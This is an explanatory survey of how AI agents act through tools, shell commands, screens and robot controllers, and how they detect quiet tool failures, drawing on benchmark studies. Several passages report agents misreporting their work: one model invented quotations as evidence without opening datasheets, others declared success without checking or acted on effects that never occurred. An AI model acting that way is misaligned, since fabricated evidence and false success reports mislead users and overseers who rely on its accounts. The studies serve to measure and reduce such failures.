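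These forecasts would not catch every false premise. When GPT-5 tried to enter the repository, a forecast of "no test result, clean exit" would probably have been correct even though the agent was in the wrong folder. The agent might have written "I am inside the repository" in its summary, but ANTE doesn't check the summaries. A forecast would have exposed the error only if the agent had run a command whose result depended on the folder, such as `git rev-parse --show-toplevel`.

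## When does an agent notice that a tool has returned something wrong?

Many of an agent's tools work through an API. The harness sends a request to a website or database, and the reply normally contains named fields with their values and a status code that shows whether the server handled the request. The reply often leaves out how old the data is, whether there is more, and whether the server filled in a setting the request left blank.

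### Loud and quiet failures

Suppose an agent asks a travel site's API for fares from Paris to Rome for a parent and child. If the airline's system doesn't respond, the agent may receive:

```
status: 504
error:  "The airline did not respond in time"
```

This is a loud failure, a fault that the tool reports with an explicit error. The same breakdown could instead produce this reply, with 200, the web's standard code for success:

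```
status: 200
route:  "Paris to Rome"
fares:  [118, 134, 152]
```

Here the server has returned fares it saved yesterday. It has listed only three of the 41 available, and it has priced them for one adult because the request didn't give the number of passengers. The reply doesn't include any of this information or the currency, so the agent may tell the user that the trip costs €118.

A quiet failure is a fault that produces normal-looking or empty output and no error, like the change of directory that left GPT-5 outside its repository. In the fare example, the agent can't detect the fault from the server's reply alone, because the same three fares could have been current and complete. It needs other evidence, such as a fare from earlier in the conversation or a second source.

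*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites a real incident in which a tool returned a saved error page as if it were ordinary content, and the agent turned it into a confident, invented analysis. In that system, people reading the output were the first to catch 70 per cent of the quiet failures.

### Kraishan's experiment with four faults

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often agents react to each kind of failure. The experiment used 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and travel booking. Software between the agent and these services spoiled at most one tool call per run and let later calls work normally. It could inject four faults:

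- a timeout error;
- an error reporting that a tool was no longer available;
- an error rejecting the name of a parameter, as if the service had renamed it;
- a corrupted value with no error, such as a number 20 to 60 per cent off or a list with one item missing.

Six models attempted the tasks, with one reasoning model and one ordinary model from each of the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Of the 1,920 runs, Kraishan excluded 226 in which the planned fault never occurred. Another language model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, then read the tool call, the result and the agent's next words, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

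| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout error | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing-tool error | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed-parameter error | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents reacted to 91.3 per cent of explicit errors and 58.8 per cent of corrupted values. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of cases when the call had succeeded, so their complaints make a poor alarm. If one reply in twenty is quietly wrong and agents react at these rates, the share of complaints that concern a wrong value is

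(0.05 × 0.588) / (0.05 × 0.588 + 0.95 × 0.268) ≈ 0.10.

The other nine in ten would be false alarms.

The last column needs a different baseline because models don't make the same choices every time. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time. Against that baseline, only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Corrupted values look harmless here because the measure covers what the agent changed in the service but not what it told the user. For example, an agent that reads a wrong share price and repeats it to the user still leaves the trading account in the correct state.

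Across 450 matched pairs of runs with faults, reasoning models treated the result as a problem less often than ordinary models from the same family, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Kraishan could count only what an agent wrote, so a reasoning model that worked around a bad value without mentioning it would have counted as missing it, which may explain some of the 9.3-point gap. The gap was 16.6 points in the Qwen pair, far larger than in the other two, and three pairs of models are too few for a general conclusion about reasoning models.

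Kraishan also added a line to the two Claude models' prompt telling them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. Their detection rate for corrupted values went from 60.6 to 59.6 per cent.

None of the six models is among today's strongest, and the tasks are few and simulated. The judging model agreed with Kraishan's labels in 86 per cent of the 92 runs that both coded. That is accurate enough to support the 32-point gap between loud and quiet failures, but the smaller differences are less certain.

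### Why a warning helped in 2024

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) found that a simple warning could help a great deal. They gave five models arithmetic problems together with the output of a broken calculator. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25. In some runs, they added a warning to the prompt that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked the model to verify the output. The table shows how often the models gave the right answer when asked to reason step by step.

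| Model | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% |
| Command-R | 29% | 42% |
| Command-R+ | 60% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93% | 95% |

Kraishan suggests that the type of task explains the different results. In the calculator test, the model saw a single output, while Kraishan's agents had to spot the fault in the middle of a longer plan. The models also differed. The two that already did well in the calculator test gained only two or three points from the warning, and the newer models in Kraishan's experiment may also have had little to gain from a general reminder.

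A model can also recalculate (2 + 3) × 5, but it can't work out a bank balance or today's fare. A second test by Sun and colleagues supports this explanation. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 to judge the output of two tools in ALFRED, a simulation of household robots. One tool labelled objects in a picture and the other chose the robot's next movement. They scored the answers with F1, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. When the models weren't asked to reason step by step, the warning didn't change their scores for object labels, which stayed at 68 for GPT-4o and 60 for Gemini. For movements, GPT-4o's score went from 43 to 42 and Gemini's from 49 to 55. A checklist of specific ways a movement could fail raised Gemini's score to 63.

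Warnings also led GPT-3.5 and Command-R to reject many correct results when the models were asked only whether to accept or reject the calculator's output.

### The same wrong value given to ten newer models

In Kraishan's experiment, each agent reached the fault by its own route, whereas *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave every agent the same history. It stopped recorded runs of nine e-commerce workflows, such as product recommendation, at 167 points where a later step depended on a particular value. The history then ended with the correct value, a plausible wrong one or an explicit error. From there, the agent could take up to 25 more steps. If it repeated the recorded call that had produced the value, it received the correct answer.

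| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Range for all ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task solved, correct value | 76.5% | 71.6% | 71.6–82.7% |
| Task solved, explicit error | 50.7% | 52.6% | 50.7–56.4% |
| Task solved, wrong value | 40.3% | 36.3% | 27.7–40.3% |
| Noticed the explicit error | 57.9% | 59.4% | 46.8–59.4% |
| Noticed the wrong value | 33.6% | 28.0% | 20.8–33.6% |

Every model did worse with a wrong value that raised no error than with an explicit error at the same point, so Kraishan's main finding also holds for much stronger models. The rates of noticing are lower than Kraishan's partly because the definition is stricter, requiring an agent to identify the anomaly and then act on it. The agent had also inherited the value from earlier in the record, and it may check such a value less carefully than the result of its own latest call.

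A language model judged whether each task had been solved. In a check of 100 runs, it accepted 69 answers, while a majority of human readers accepted 89. The true success rates may be higher than those in the table, but the same judge scored all three conditions.

Agents that noticed a wrong value and called its source again solved 65.5 per cent of their tasks, compared with 38.7 per cent for those that noticed but didn't call it again. However, agents called the source again in only 147 of the 1,575 runs with a wrong value, and got the correct value in 87 of those.

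In one run, the researchers changed the category of an article in a user's history from stocks to cats. GLM-5.2 then had to decide whether the user's main interest was finance or pets. It checked summaries of videos the user had watched, which covered comedy and daily life. It took the lack of finance videos as support for pets and recommended cat food. In another run, Qwen3.6-35B called the source again and received the correct time window for a live broadcast. Several steps later, it replaced that window with a ten-minute one of its own and gave the wrong answer.

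### How a fault travels from a database to an answer

These experiments used deliberately introduced faults, but Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for existing ones in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases. A request passes from the agent to a wrapper, a small program that translates it for the API, then to the API, and finally to the underlying database, which the researchers call the tool. The reply returns by the same route, and each step can lose information.

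A language model compared each biological database's documentation with its API and wrapper and proposed possible faults. An agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite then ran queries designed to expose them. Two of the researchers manually checked 198 test cases for 15 databases and confirmed 91 failures, 52 of them in APIs and 25 in wrappers.

| Where the fault arises | Example | Possible consequence |
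|---|---|---|
| Database | ChIP-Atlas files a chemically modified form of the protein SMAD3 under plain SMAD3 | The agent treats results for two forms as results for one |
| API | Expression Atlas returns gene activity values without their unit | The agent has to guess the unit |
| Wrapper | The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of microbes, drops quality scores that the API supplies | The agent can't tell a reliable genome from a poor one |
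| Agent | The agent reads a ChIP-Atlas score of 500 as a raw count | The agent misstates the strength of the evidence |

The score in the last row follows the formula

score = −10 × log₁₀(*q*),

where *q* measures the risk that a finding is a false positive. A score of 500 therefore means *q* = 10⁻⁵⁰, which is overwhelming evidence and has nothing to do with a count of 500.

A fault can grow as it moves along the chain. EMDB, a database of molecular structures, holds more than 61,000 entries, but a search through ToolUniverse returns at most 1,000. Suppose 4,000 entries match a query:

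1. The database contains all 4,000.
2. The search returns 1,000 and reports success.
3. The agent receives a long, well-formed list with no sign that 3,000 entries are missing.
4. The agent reports that 1,000 structures match, or that no structure has a feature that in fact occurs only among the other 3,000.

Singh and colleagues use the term "silent amplification" for what happened when a limit on the length of a list led to a false scientific claim. They observed that the agent usually told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that results might be cut short.

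The researchers chose cases where they already suspected a fault, so the 91 failures in 198 cases don't show that nearly half of all tool calls go wrong. Very few of the failures began with the agent, but this may also be because the search started from gaps in documentation.

The harness can also fail without an obvious error. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, tested agents that extract specifications from the datasheets of electronic components. For one Qwen model, a setting meant to keep the final answer in a fixed format also stopped the model from making any tool calls, so it never opened the datasheets. It invented quotations as evidence but still gave the right values and passed the accuracy test on every item, so the failure was visible only in the log of tool calls.

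Ye and Lin then wrote two simple rules that use such logs to flag a run if the agent never opened the document or never searched its text or tables. The rules flagged none of 207 sound runs and caught all 50 planted faults. But each planted fault removed exactly the calls that the rules check for, and the rules can't detect an agent that opens the document and misreads it.

### Do agents respond to the error or to the content?

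Kraishan concludes that agents respond to "the error channel rather than to the content" of a reply. The detection rates for the three loud faults support this, because they were almost the same even though each fault calls for a different response (trying again, finding another tool, or changing the request). Zhang and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence, because its conditions differed only in the ending of the history.

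But agents do pay some attention to content. In Kraishan's runs, they questioned corrupted values more than twice as often as correct ones. In the e-commerce tasks, they noticed 34 per cent of shifted numbers but only about 10 per cent of categories that were too broad or too narrow. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong category looks odd only in context. For example, "Cats" looks like an ordinary interest unless the agent compares it with the rest of the user's history.

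An explicit error also has two advantages that have little to do with attention. It removes the bad value, so the agent can't pass it on by mistake, and it is unambiguous evidence of a fault. A plausible wrong value may have nothing in the prompt to contradict it. Zhang and colleagues left outdated values out of their tests because the agents had no way to recognise them. Some of the gap between how agents handle explicit errors and plausible wrong values therefore comes from missing evidence, which an agent can't make up for by reading the reply more carefully. The rest seems to come from agents not using evidence that they have or could get with one more call. These experiments don't show how much each cause contributes.

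### Which remedies work?

A separate checking step changes agents' behaviour more than an extra line in the prompt does. Zhang and colleagues built State Checker, which makes the model stop before using each tool result and consider whether to trust or verify it. They tested it with three models on 81 of the 167 points. All three noticed more errors and returned to the source more often, and GLM-5.2 did so more than three times as often. The share of tasks solved rose only modestly, and for Claude Opus 4.8 it didn't rise at all.

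A program can also check tool results. Panthi and Abdelfattah's Outcome Monitors learn rules from fault-free runs, for example that a price is always positive or that the order number in a reply matches the one in the request. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor keeps the result and adds a note that states the broken rule and lists other tools the agent could try. The agent can ignore the note.

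On 80 difficult workflows with planted faults, four models together completed 35 of 320 runs without the monitor and 90 with it. Most of that gain seems to have come from the list of tools. In a separate test, a note without the list did no better than no note, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. Like the results for State Checker, this suggests that an agent also needs a way to continue once it suspects a fault.

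Learned rules catch only some kinds of error. When Panthi and Abdelfattah planted faults modelled on real incidents, the monitor detected about 46 per cent of them. In one breakdown, it caught 25 of 30 errors in structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 errors in plausible text. On the travel site, it would flag a fare of −€118 but miss an outdated fare of €118.

Checking a second, independent source could catch the outdated fare, but it requires another call. Repeating the call to the same source may not help. The faults in Kraishan's experiment disappeared on the next call, and a repeated call in the e-commerce tests returned clean data, but a real server may return the same saved fares every time. More suspicion can also lead an agent to reject correct results. *ToolFailBench*, a set of 1,000 tasks in fields such as finance and medicine, includes questions where the model has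 to trust a value it wouldn't have guessed. It counts ignoring such a result, inventing a result and calling a tool unnecessarily as failures. The best of 19 models used its tools correctly in 86 per cent of cases.

Singh and colleagues recommend that APIs and wrappers state their limits in a form that software can read, and that those limits stay attached to the data until the final answer. The quiet reply from the travel site might then become:

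```
status:      200
route:       "Paris to Rome"
fares:       [118, 134, 152]
currency:    "EUR"
retrieved:   "yesterday, 16:20"
returned:    "3 of 41"
passengers:  "1 adult (default)"
options:     "refresh, next page, set passengers"
```

The agent can now see that the fares are old, incomplete and priced for the wrong number of people. The results for Outcome Monitors suggest that the most useful part is the last line, which gives the agent instructions for dealing with these problems. Singh and colleagues did not test their proposal. It also depends on developers knowing the limits of their service, so it would help with a capped list or a default setting but not with a number that is wrong in the database.

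## What can an agent do with tool calls, commands, clicks and keystrokes?

An effector is any means by which a model's output changes something outside the model. On a computer, effectors range from tool calls, which specify exactly what should change, to mouse clicks, which specify only a position on the screen. Less structured actions work with more programs, but the agent has to work out more.

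### One calendar change at four levels

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a budget meeting from 8 to 9 October 2026. With a tool call, the model fills in named arguments and the calendar service does the rest:

```
update_event(event="budget-review", date="2026-10-09")
```

With a shell command, the agent can edit the file that stores the meeting. This command replaces the old date on every line that contains it:

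```
sed -i 's/20261008T/20261009T/' budget.ics
```

To change a meeting's date, an agent that can refer to interface elements by name opens the meeting in the calendar program, enters "09/10/2026" in the "Date" field and presses "Save". An agent that uses raw mouse and keyboard input double-clicks at the meeting's coordinates, triple-clicks the date to select it, types the new date and clicks where it sees the "Save" button.

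| Level | Actions | What can go wrong | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 1 | The agent names the wrong meeting | Usually a status, and sometimes the new date |
| Shell command | 1 | The command also moves other meetings in the file | Nothing, with exit status 0 even if the old date wasn't there |
| Named element | 3 | A program with American settings reads the date as 10 September | An error if the element is missing, otherwise the new state of the interface |
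| Raw input | 4 | The triple-click selects the title, and the date replaces it | "OK", and a screenshot if the agent requests one |

According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), the effect of a click depends on its coordinates, timing, window layout, brief notifications, hidden state and the current keyboard focus. The paper recommends using structured calls where they are adequate and using the screen only when they are not.

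The `sed` command shows that exit codes are not always the unambiguous signals of success or failure that *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes. The paper also warns that commands are harder to reverse than clicks and have larger consequences. The calendar example supports this, since one command can move hundreds of meetings before anyone looks at the result.

### Screens against command lines

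*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared screen and command-line agents on 440 desktop tasks in 18 programs. Both kinds of agent received the same instructions and faced the same automated checks of the final result. Screen agents could use only screenshots, the mouse and the keyboard. Command-line agents had to use a ready-made set of commands for each program and could not edit its files directly.

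The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1 per cent of the tasks. The best command-line agent, the newer GPT-5.5, completed 48.2 per cent but took 188 seconds per task, compared with 456 for the screen agent. GPT-5.4 completed only 24.3 per cent when it used commands.

The ready-made commands were often the problem, because they could satisfy only 37.6 per cent of the individual checks. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 repair them, its score rose to 69.3 per cent. That score is a best case, because the repairs drew on the same checks that graded the tasks. Even so, the agent did slightly worse on spreadsheets and no better on web tasks.

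Some tasks are easier through a command line and others through a screen. Every command-line agent completed a four-page diagram, but no screen agent did because the diagram needed too many separate mouse actions. When the task was to add chapter labels to an audio file, all the screen agents succeeded and all the command-line agents failed, because the commands couldn't reliably create the labels.

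Screen agents can fail even when they are told the steps. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 explicit menu paths and button names for 176 tasks, its average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but its success rate hardly changed, rising from 59.7 to 60.2 per cent.

Other comparisons have mixed results. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a command-line agent could also write its own scripts, yet it passed fewer of 343 tasks than the screen agents did, though it was faster. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), all three command-line agents beat all three screen agents on 45 phone tasks, but the tasks were chosen to favour commands. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of action format. It gave the same Gemini Flash models the same operations either on a screen or through an API, and the scores differed by at most four points. Much of the disagreement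 between studies therefore seems to come from differences in the operations each interface offers.

An agent can also combine the levels. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that alternates between screen actions and commands within one task and batches actions, as agents in OSWorld 2.0 did. It scored 79.5 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, second to Claude Opus 4.8 among the models compared. That score covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much combining screen actions and commands contributes.

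### SWE-agent and the design of actions

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, introduced the term "agent-computer interface" for the commands an agent can use and the form in which results come back. They argued that language models are a new kind of user, with different needs from people, and built an interface for repairing software:

- A search command lists at most 50 results. If there are more, it returns none and suggests a narrower search.
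- A file viewer shows 100 numbered lines and states how many lines lie above and below them.
- An editing command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. If the edit introduces a serious error, such as a missing bracket, the command discards it and shows the agent the error.

The researchers tested the interface with GPT-4 Turbo on 300 real faults from SWE-bench, then removed or changed one part at a time.

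| Interface | Faults repaired |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent interface | 18.0% |
| No error check on edits | 15.0% |
| No editing command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results one at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Ordinary shell only | 11.0% |

Differences of two or three points amount to fewer than ten tasks and could be chance, but larger differences are informative. The agent did worse with a search command that showed results one at a time, as many editors for people do, than with no search command. It stepped through every match and used up its budget or its context window.

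The editing command made the most difference. Without it, the agent had to rewrite whole files or use commands such as `sed`, which print nothing after a change. Yang and colleagues also replaced empty results with the message "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output". This makes it easier for the agent to interpret the result of a successful `mv`, which prints nothing. But if the harness adds the message to every empty result, the agent also sees it after a command that fails without printing an error.

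### Do stronger models still need special tools?

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave four open models either a full set of tools for reading, searching and editing files, or only a shell. The rest of the harness stayed the same.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, all tools | SWE-bench Verified, shell only | Terminal-Bench 2.1, all tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1, shell only |
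|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The smallest Nemotron model needed tools beyond the shell. When it had only a shell on Terminal-Bench, 66 per cent of its runs ended after it tried to call tools that weren't there. The largest model did better with only a shell than with the extra tools and cost 53 per cent less on SWE-bench Verified, apparently because it combined several operations in one command.

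The effect of giving Mistral only a shell depended on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, it ended 32.8 per cent of runs without editing any file, compared with 1.2 per cent when it had all its tools. On Terminal-Bench, it scored higher with only the shell, but by just six of 89 tasks. Removing the tools also removed their automatic error checks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer actions available.

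The harness also affects how a model works. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) compared how often agents searched, edited and tested, scoring the difference from 0 bits (identical patterns) to 1 bit (completely different patterns). Moving a model to another harness changed its pattern by 0.17 to 0.35 bits. Further training changed it by at most 0.0029 bits when the harness stayed the same.

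OpenDev, an open-source coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), has the model edit a file by quoting the old text and supplying a replacement. The model often gets the spaces or indentation of the old text slightly wrong, so if OpenDev finds no exact match, it tries eight progressively looser ones. If the text matches several places, OpenDev returns an error, because a guess could change the wrong place. After an edit, its reply to the model lists up to 20 programming errors. Bui reports that the looser matching resolved most failed edits, but gives no controlled comparison.

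### Tactile's order of preference

Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026), in *TACTILE*, apply the same idea to desktop programs. Their software, Tactile, sits between an existing agent and the computer, mainly on macOS, and prefers the most structured information available:

1. It uses the accessibility tree where it can. If "Save" appears there as a button that supports a press action, Tactile presses it without moving the pointer.
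2. If the tree has no useful entry, it recognises text in the screenshot and clicks the centre of the word "Save".
3. If neither works, the agent chooses a position from the image. Video timelines and drawing canvases often require this.

Tactile merges overlapping evidence, such as a button in the tree and a word at the same position, into one candidate. The model chooses a candidate, Tactile carries out the action, and the agent then checks whether a value has changed or a dialog has closed. Grounding and clicking are separate steps, so a developer can see which one failed.

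The trees can be large. In a recorded Zoom task to schedule a meeting for Friday evening, the first screen gave 52 candidates after filtering, and a later snapshot with the date picker open contained 468 elements.

Tactile raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 41.1 to 50.0 per cent on desktop tasks based on the macOSWorld benchmark. The rate rose by ten percentage points on tasks with useful accessibility information and by about six on the others.

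Liu and colleagues also report gains of 2 to 11 points for four agents on 96 tasks, but these figures are less informative. For each task, they compared one run without Tactile to the best of three runs, which were that same run and two with Tactile. The combined score could never be lower than the baseline, and some of the gain may come from having three attempts.

### HIDAgent: video in, mouse and keyboard out

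*HIDAgent* (Bigham, 2026) describes a three-part kit that costs less than $30 and connects an agent's computer to a separate target device with almost no structured interface. One part captures the target's video output, and the other two turn the agent's commands into the signals of an ordinary USB mouse and keyboard. The target needs no special software, so the same agent can operate a Windows laptop, a Mac or a phone, though some devices require a change of settings.

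A real mouse reports movement and never an absolute position, so HIDAgent can't simply send the pointer to the coordinates of "Save". It first pushes the pointer into the top-left corner, then moves it by known amounts and compares screenshots. If a movement of 100 units shifts the pointer by 150 pixels, then

scale = 150 / 100 = 1.5 pixels per unit.

To reach a point 600 pixels to the right of the corner, the pointer has to move 600 / 1.5 = 400 units. HIDAgent sends this as 40 movements of 10 units, because many operating systems accelerate the pointer during large movements, which would make it overshoot. It also adds short delays between commands, because the target devices did not respond reliably when signals arrived faster than a person could produce them.

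Bigham tested two agents informally on four operating systems. Both completed some steps of everyday tasks, such as opening a new note, but had trouble finding the right position on large desktop screens. These trials show that the connection works, but they don't measure how reliable it is.

### Sent, accepted and achieved

After a click, HIDAgent's controller replies `{"result": "success"}`. This means only that it sent the signals. For the calendar change, an agent has to distinguish three facts:

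- The request was sent: the harness or controller passed it on.
- The request was accepted: the calendar program or service received it and began or completed the operation without reporting an error.
- The intended effect occurred: the budget meeting is now on 9 October.

Replies to an agent's commands differ in how much they show. OpenDev marks a background command as running, completed, failed or killed. "Running" shows that the computer accepted the command, and "completed" shows that it ended with exit status 0, but neither shows that the command had the intended effect, such as moving a meeting. The agent has to check the meeting afterwards, preferably by a different method from the one it used to change it. If it edited the calendar file, for example, it can check the date in the calendar program, which may still be using the old version of the file.

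An agent may also receive an error when a change has succeeded, for example if a service moves the meeting and then loses its connection before it can reply. Setting the date again does no harm, but repeating a request to create a meeting can produce two. Some programs give no reliable sign of whether an action succeeded, and in such cases Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm high-risk actions.

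### Actions that don't fit the observations

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models act on effects that never occurred. It defines a hallucination as an action based on invented or misread information, and sorts hallucinations by whether they contradict the task instructions, the history of the run, or the current observation.

In one example, an agent had to send passwords to two colleagues. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open a conversation with Mark Johnson, but its click command was invalid. The page still showed Mike's conversation, but the agent assumed it had switched and sent Mark's password to Mike.

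The benchmark stops recorded runs just before such a decision and asks a model for the next action. Another model, o4-mini, scores that action 2 if it fits the evidence, 1 if it is incomplete and 0 if it is a hallucination. The hallucination rate is

number of actions with score 0 / number of test cases.

The cases cover six situations: questions the agent can't answer, actions that don't have the expected effect, impossible goals, unclear instructions, earlier steps that were repeated or mistaken, and pop-ups. The table gives rates for five of the models.

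| Model | All situations | Action without the expected effect | Impossible goal | Pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.0% | 20.5% | 45.7% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.8% | 26.9% | 41.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 33.9% | 38.5% | 59.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.2% | 56.4% | 55.7% | 0% |

The second column of figures most directly measures how often models confuse sending an action with achieving its effect. Even the best model in that column, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acted as if the expected change had occurred, or made a similar error, in about a fifth of cases. When the goal was impossible, models often made up a button that wasn't there and tried to click it.

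Zhang and colleagues chose moments when agents tend to go wrong, so these rates don't apply to ordinary steps. The judging model agreed with human scores in only about 76 per cent of 160 checked cases, which makes small differences between models unreliable. All the models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

In 2026, Zhou and colleagues read failed screen runs by a newer model, GPT-5.4, and found that it still sometimes made a plausible sequence of clicks and declared success without checking the saved file. They didn't count these cases separately, so their frequency is unknown.

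## How does a model move a robot, and what does it sense in return?

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes in camera images, a written instruction and usually readings from a robot's joints, and outputs a series of movement commands. Developers usually start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. The commands may not have the intended effect, because objects can weigh down the arm, block it or slip out of the gripper.

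### From a camera image to a motor

Van der Merwe, Shehab and colleagues (2026), in *TAP-VLA*, trained a robot arm to put an opaque medicine bottle in an orange container if it was full and a blue one if it was empty. They used π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. At each call, the model receives:

- images from two cameras beside the robot and one on its wrist;
- the current angles of the arm's seven joints;
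- the instruction.

The model returns a chunk of ten actions covering about one second. Each action has eight numbers: a change of angle for each joint and a command to open or close the gripper.

A conventional controller then drives the motors. It runs much faster than the model and keeps comparing each joint's measured angle with its target. A simple controller of this kind sets

torque = *K* × (target angle − measured angle) − *D* × speed,

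where *K* sets how hard the motor pulls towards the target and *D* damps the movement. Suppose *K* is 100 newton-metres per radian and a table stops the arm 0.05 radians short of its target. The motor then pushes with 100 × 0.05 = 5 newton-metres, which is a force of about 7 newtons at the end of a 0.7-metre arm. The model receives only the joint angle, so it would have to infer from the missing 0.05 radians that the arm is pressing on something.

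### Bins, compressed tokens and continuous motion

A language model chooses each token from a fixed list, but a joint angle can take any value in a range. *RT-2* (2023), an early VLA from Google, solved this by dividing the range of each number into 256 equal bins and giving each bin a token. If a shoulder joint has a range of 2 radians (about 115 degrees), one bin covers

2 / 256 = 0.0078 radians.

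With the arm stretched out to 0.7 metres, a step of one bin moves its end by 0.7 × 0.0078 metres, or about 5.5 millimetres. Rounding to the middle of a bin puts the end at most 2.7 millimetres off, though errors in several joints can add up. That is accurate enough to pick up a bottle but may not be enough to push a plug into a socket.

Bins also use many tokens. An arm that needs seven numbers per action and 50 actions per second uses 7 × 50 = 350 tokens for one second of movement, and two such arms use 700. In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) found that models trained this way made no progress at folding T-shirts at 50 actions per second or clearing a table at 20. They attribute this to repetition. A joint hardly moves in a fiftieth of a second, so during training a model can predict most tokens correctly by copying the previous one, and it learns little about the task.

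FAST compresses a whole chunk before turning it into tokens. It first rescales each joint's values to run roughly from −1 to 1. It then applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG image files also use, to describe the movement as a sum of slow and fast waves. Suppose a joint moves steadily through four positions:

0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4.

In its standard form, the transform gives 0.50, −0.22, 0 and −0.02. FAST multiplies these by ten and rounds them to 5, −2, 0 and 0. Reversing the steps gives 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38, so two non-zero numbers preserve most of the movement. Finally, FAST merges common patterns of numbers into single tokens.

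| One second of movement | Numbers per action × actions | Tokens with bins | Tokens with FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2, a robot data set | 7 × 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID, a robot data set | 7 × 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table | 7 × 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding a shirt with two arms | 14 × 50 | 700 | 53 |

The original π0 model, from the same company, doesn't use tokens for movement at all. It starts with a chunk of random numbers and turns them into a smooth movement over several steps. At each step, a trained network *v* calculates how to change the chunk *A*, given the observation *o*:

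*A*(τ + 1/*n*) = *A*(τ) + (1/*n*) × *v*(*A*(τ), *o*, τ).

Here *n* is the number of steps, and τ runs from 0 (random numbers) to 1 (finished movement). Researchers call this method flow matching. Pertsch and colleagues report that π0 produces a one-second chunk in about 100 milliseconds, while a version with FAST takes about 750 on the same graphics processor. The FAST version performed as well on their tasks and took a fifth of the computing time to train. *FASTer* (2025) tries to reduce the delay by producing action tokens in blocks.

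### Moving on an old image

If a robot carries out a one-second chunk without correction, it can't adjust to anything that happens during that second. If someone starts sliding the bottle away at 10 centimetres per second just after the cameras take their images, the bottle will be at least 10 centimetres from its position in those images by the end of the chunk. Screen agents miss moving buttons for the same reason, but a robot can also knock something over.

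A robot can replace a chunk of planned actions before finishing it. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes a common method in which the model π0.5 plans 50 actions of 20 milliseconds each, and the robot carries out 25 of them, then pauses while the model computes the next chunk. In the paper's set-up, the pause lasted about 90 milliseconds.

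Starting the computation early avoids the pause, but the new chunk may not continue smoothly from the old one. In an example from Black and colleagues, the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath. Switching halfway makes the arm jerk, and averaging the two chunks can send it towards the obstacle.

Their method, real-time chunking, computes a new chunk while the robot moves and makes it fit the old one. Take a chunk of 16 actions, with a computing delay of four actions and a new computation every five:

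- Actions 1 to 4 stay exactly as in the old chunk, because the robot will have carried them out before the new chunk is ready.
- Actions 5 to 11 can change, but the method pulls them towards the old plan with a weight that falls from 0.71 to 0.01.
- Actions 12 to 16 lie beyond the end of the old chunk, so the model plans them afresh.

This removes pauses and jerks, but the robot still acts on old images. With a delay of six actions, about what Black and colleagues measured, and a new chunk every 25 actions, each action relies on an image between 0.12 and 0.6 seconds old. The method with pauses has the same range. Real-time chunking lets the robot use newer images by replacing chunks more often without jerks. At the shortest possible interval, which here is six actions, the images are between 0.12 and 0.22 seconds old. In simulated throwing, catching and balancing tasks, shorter intervals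 always raised the success rate.

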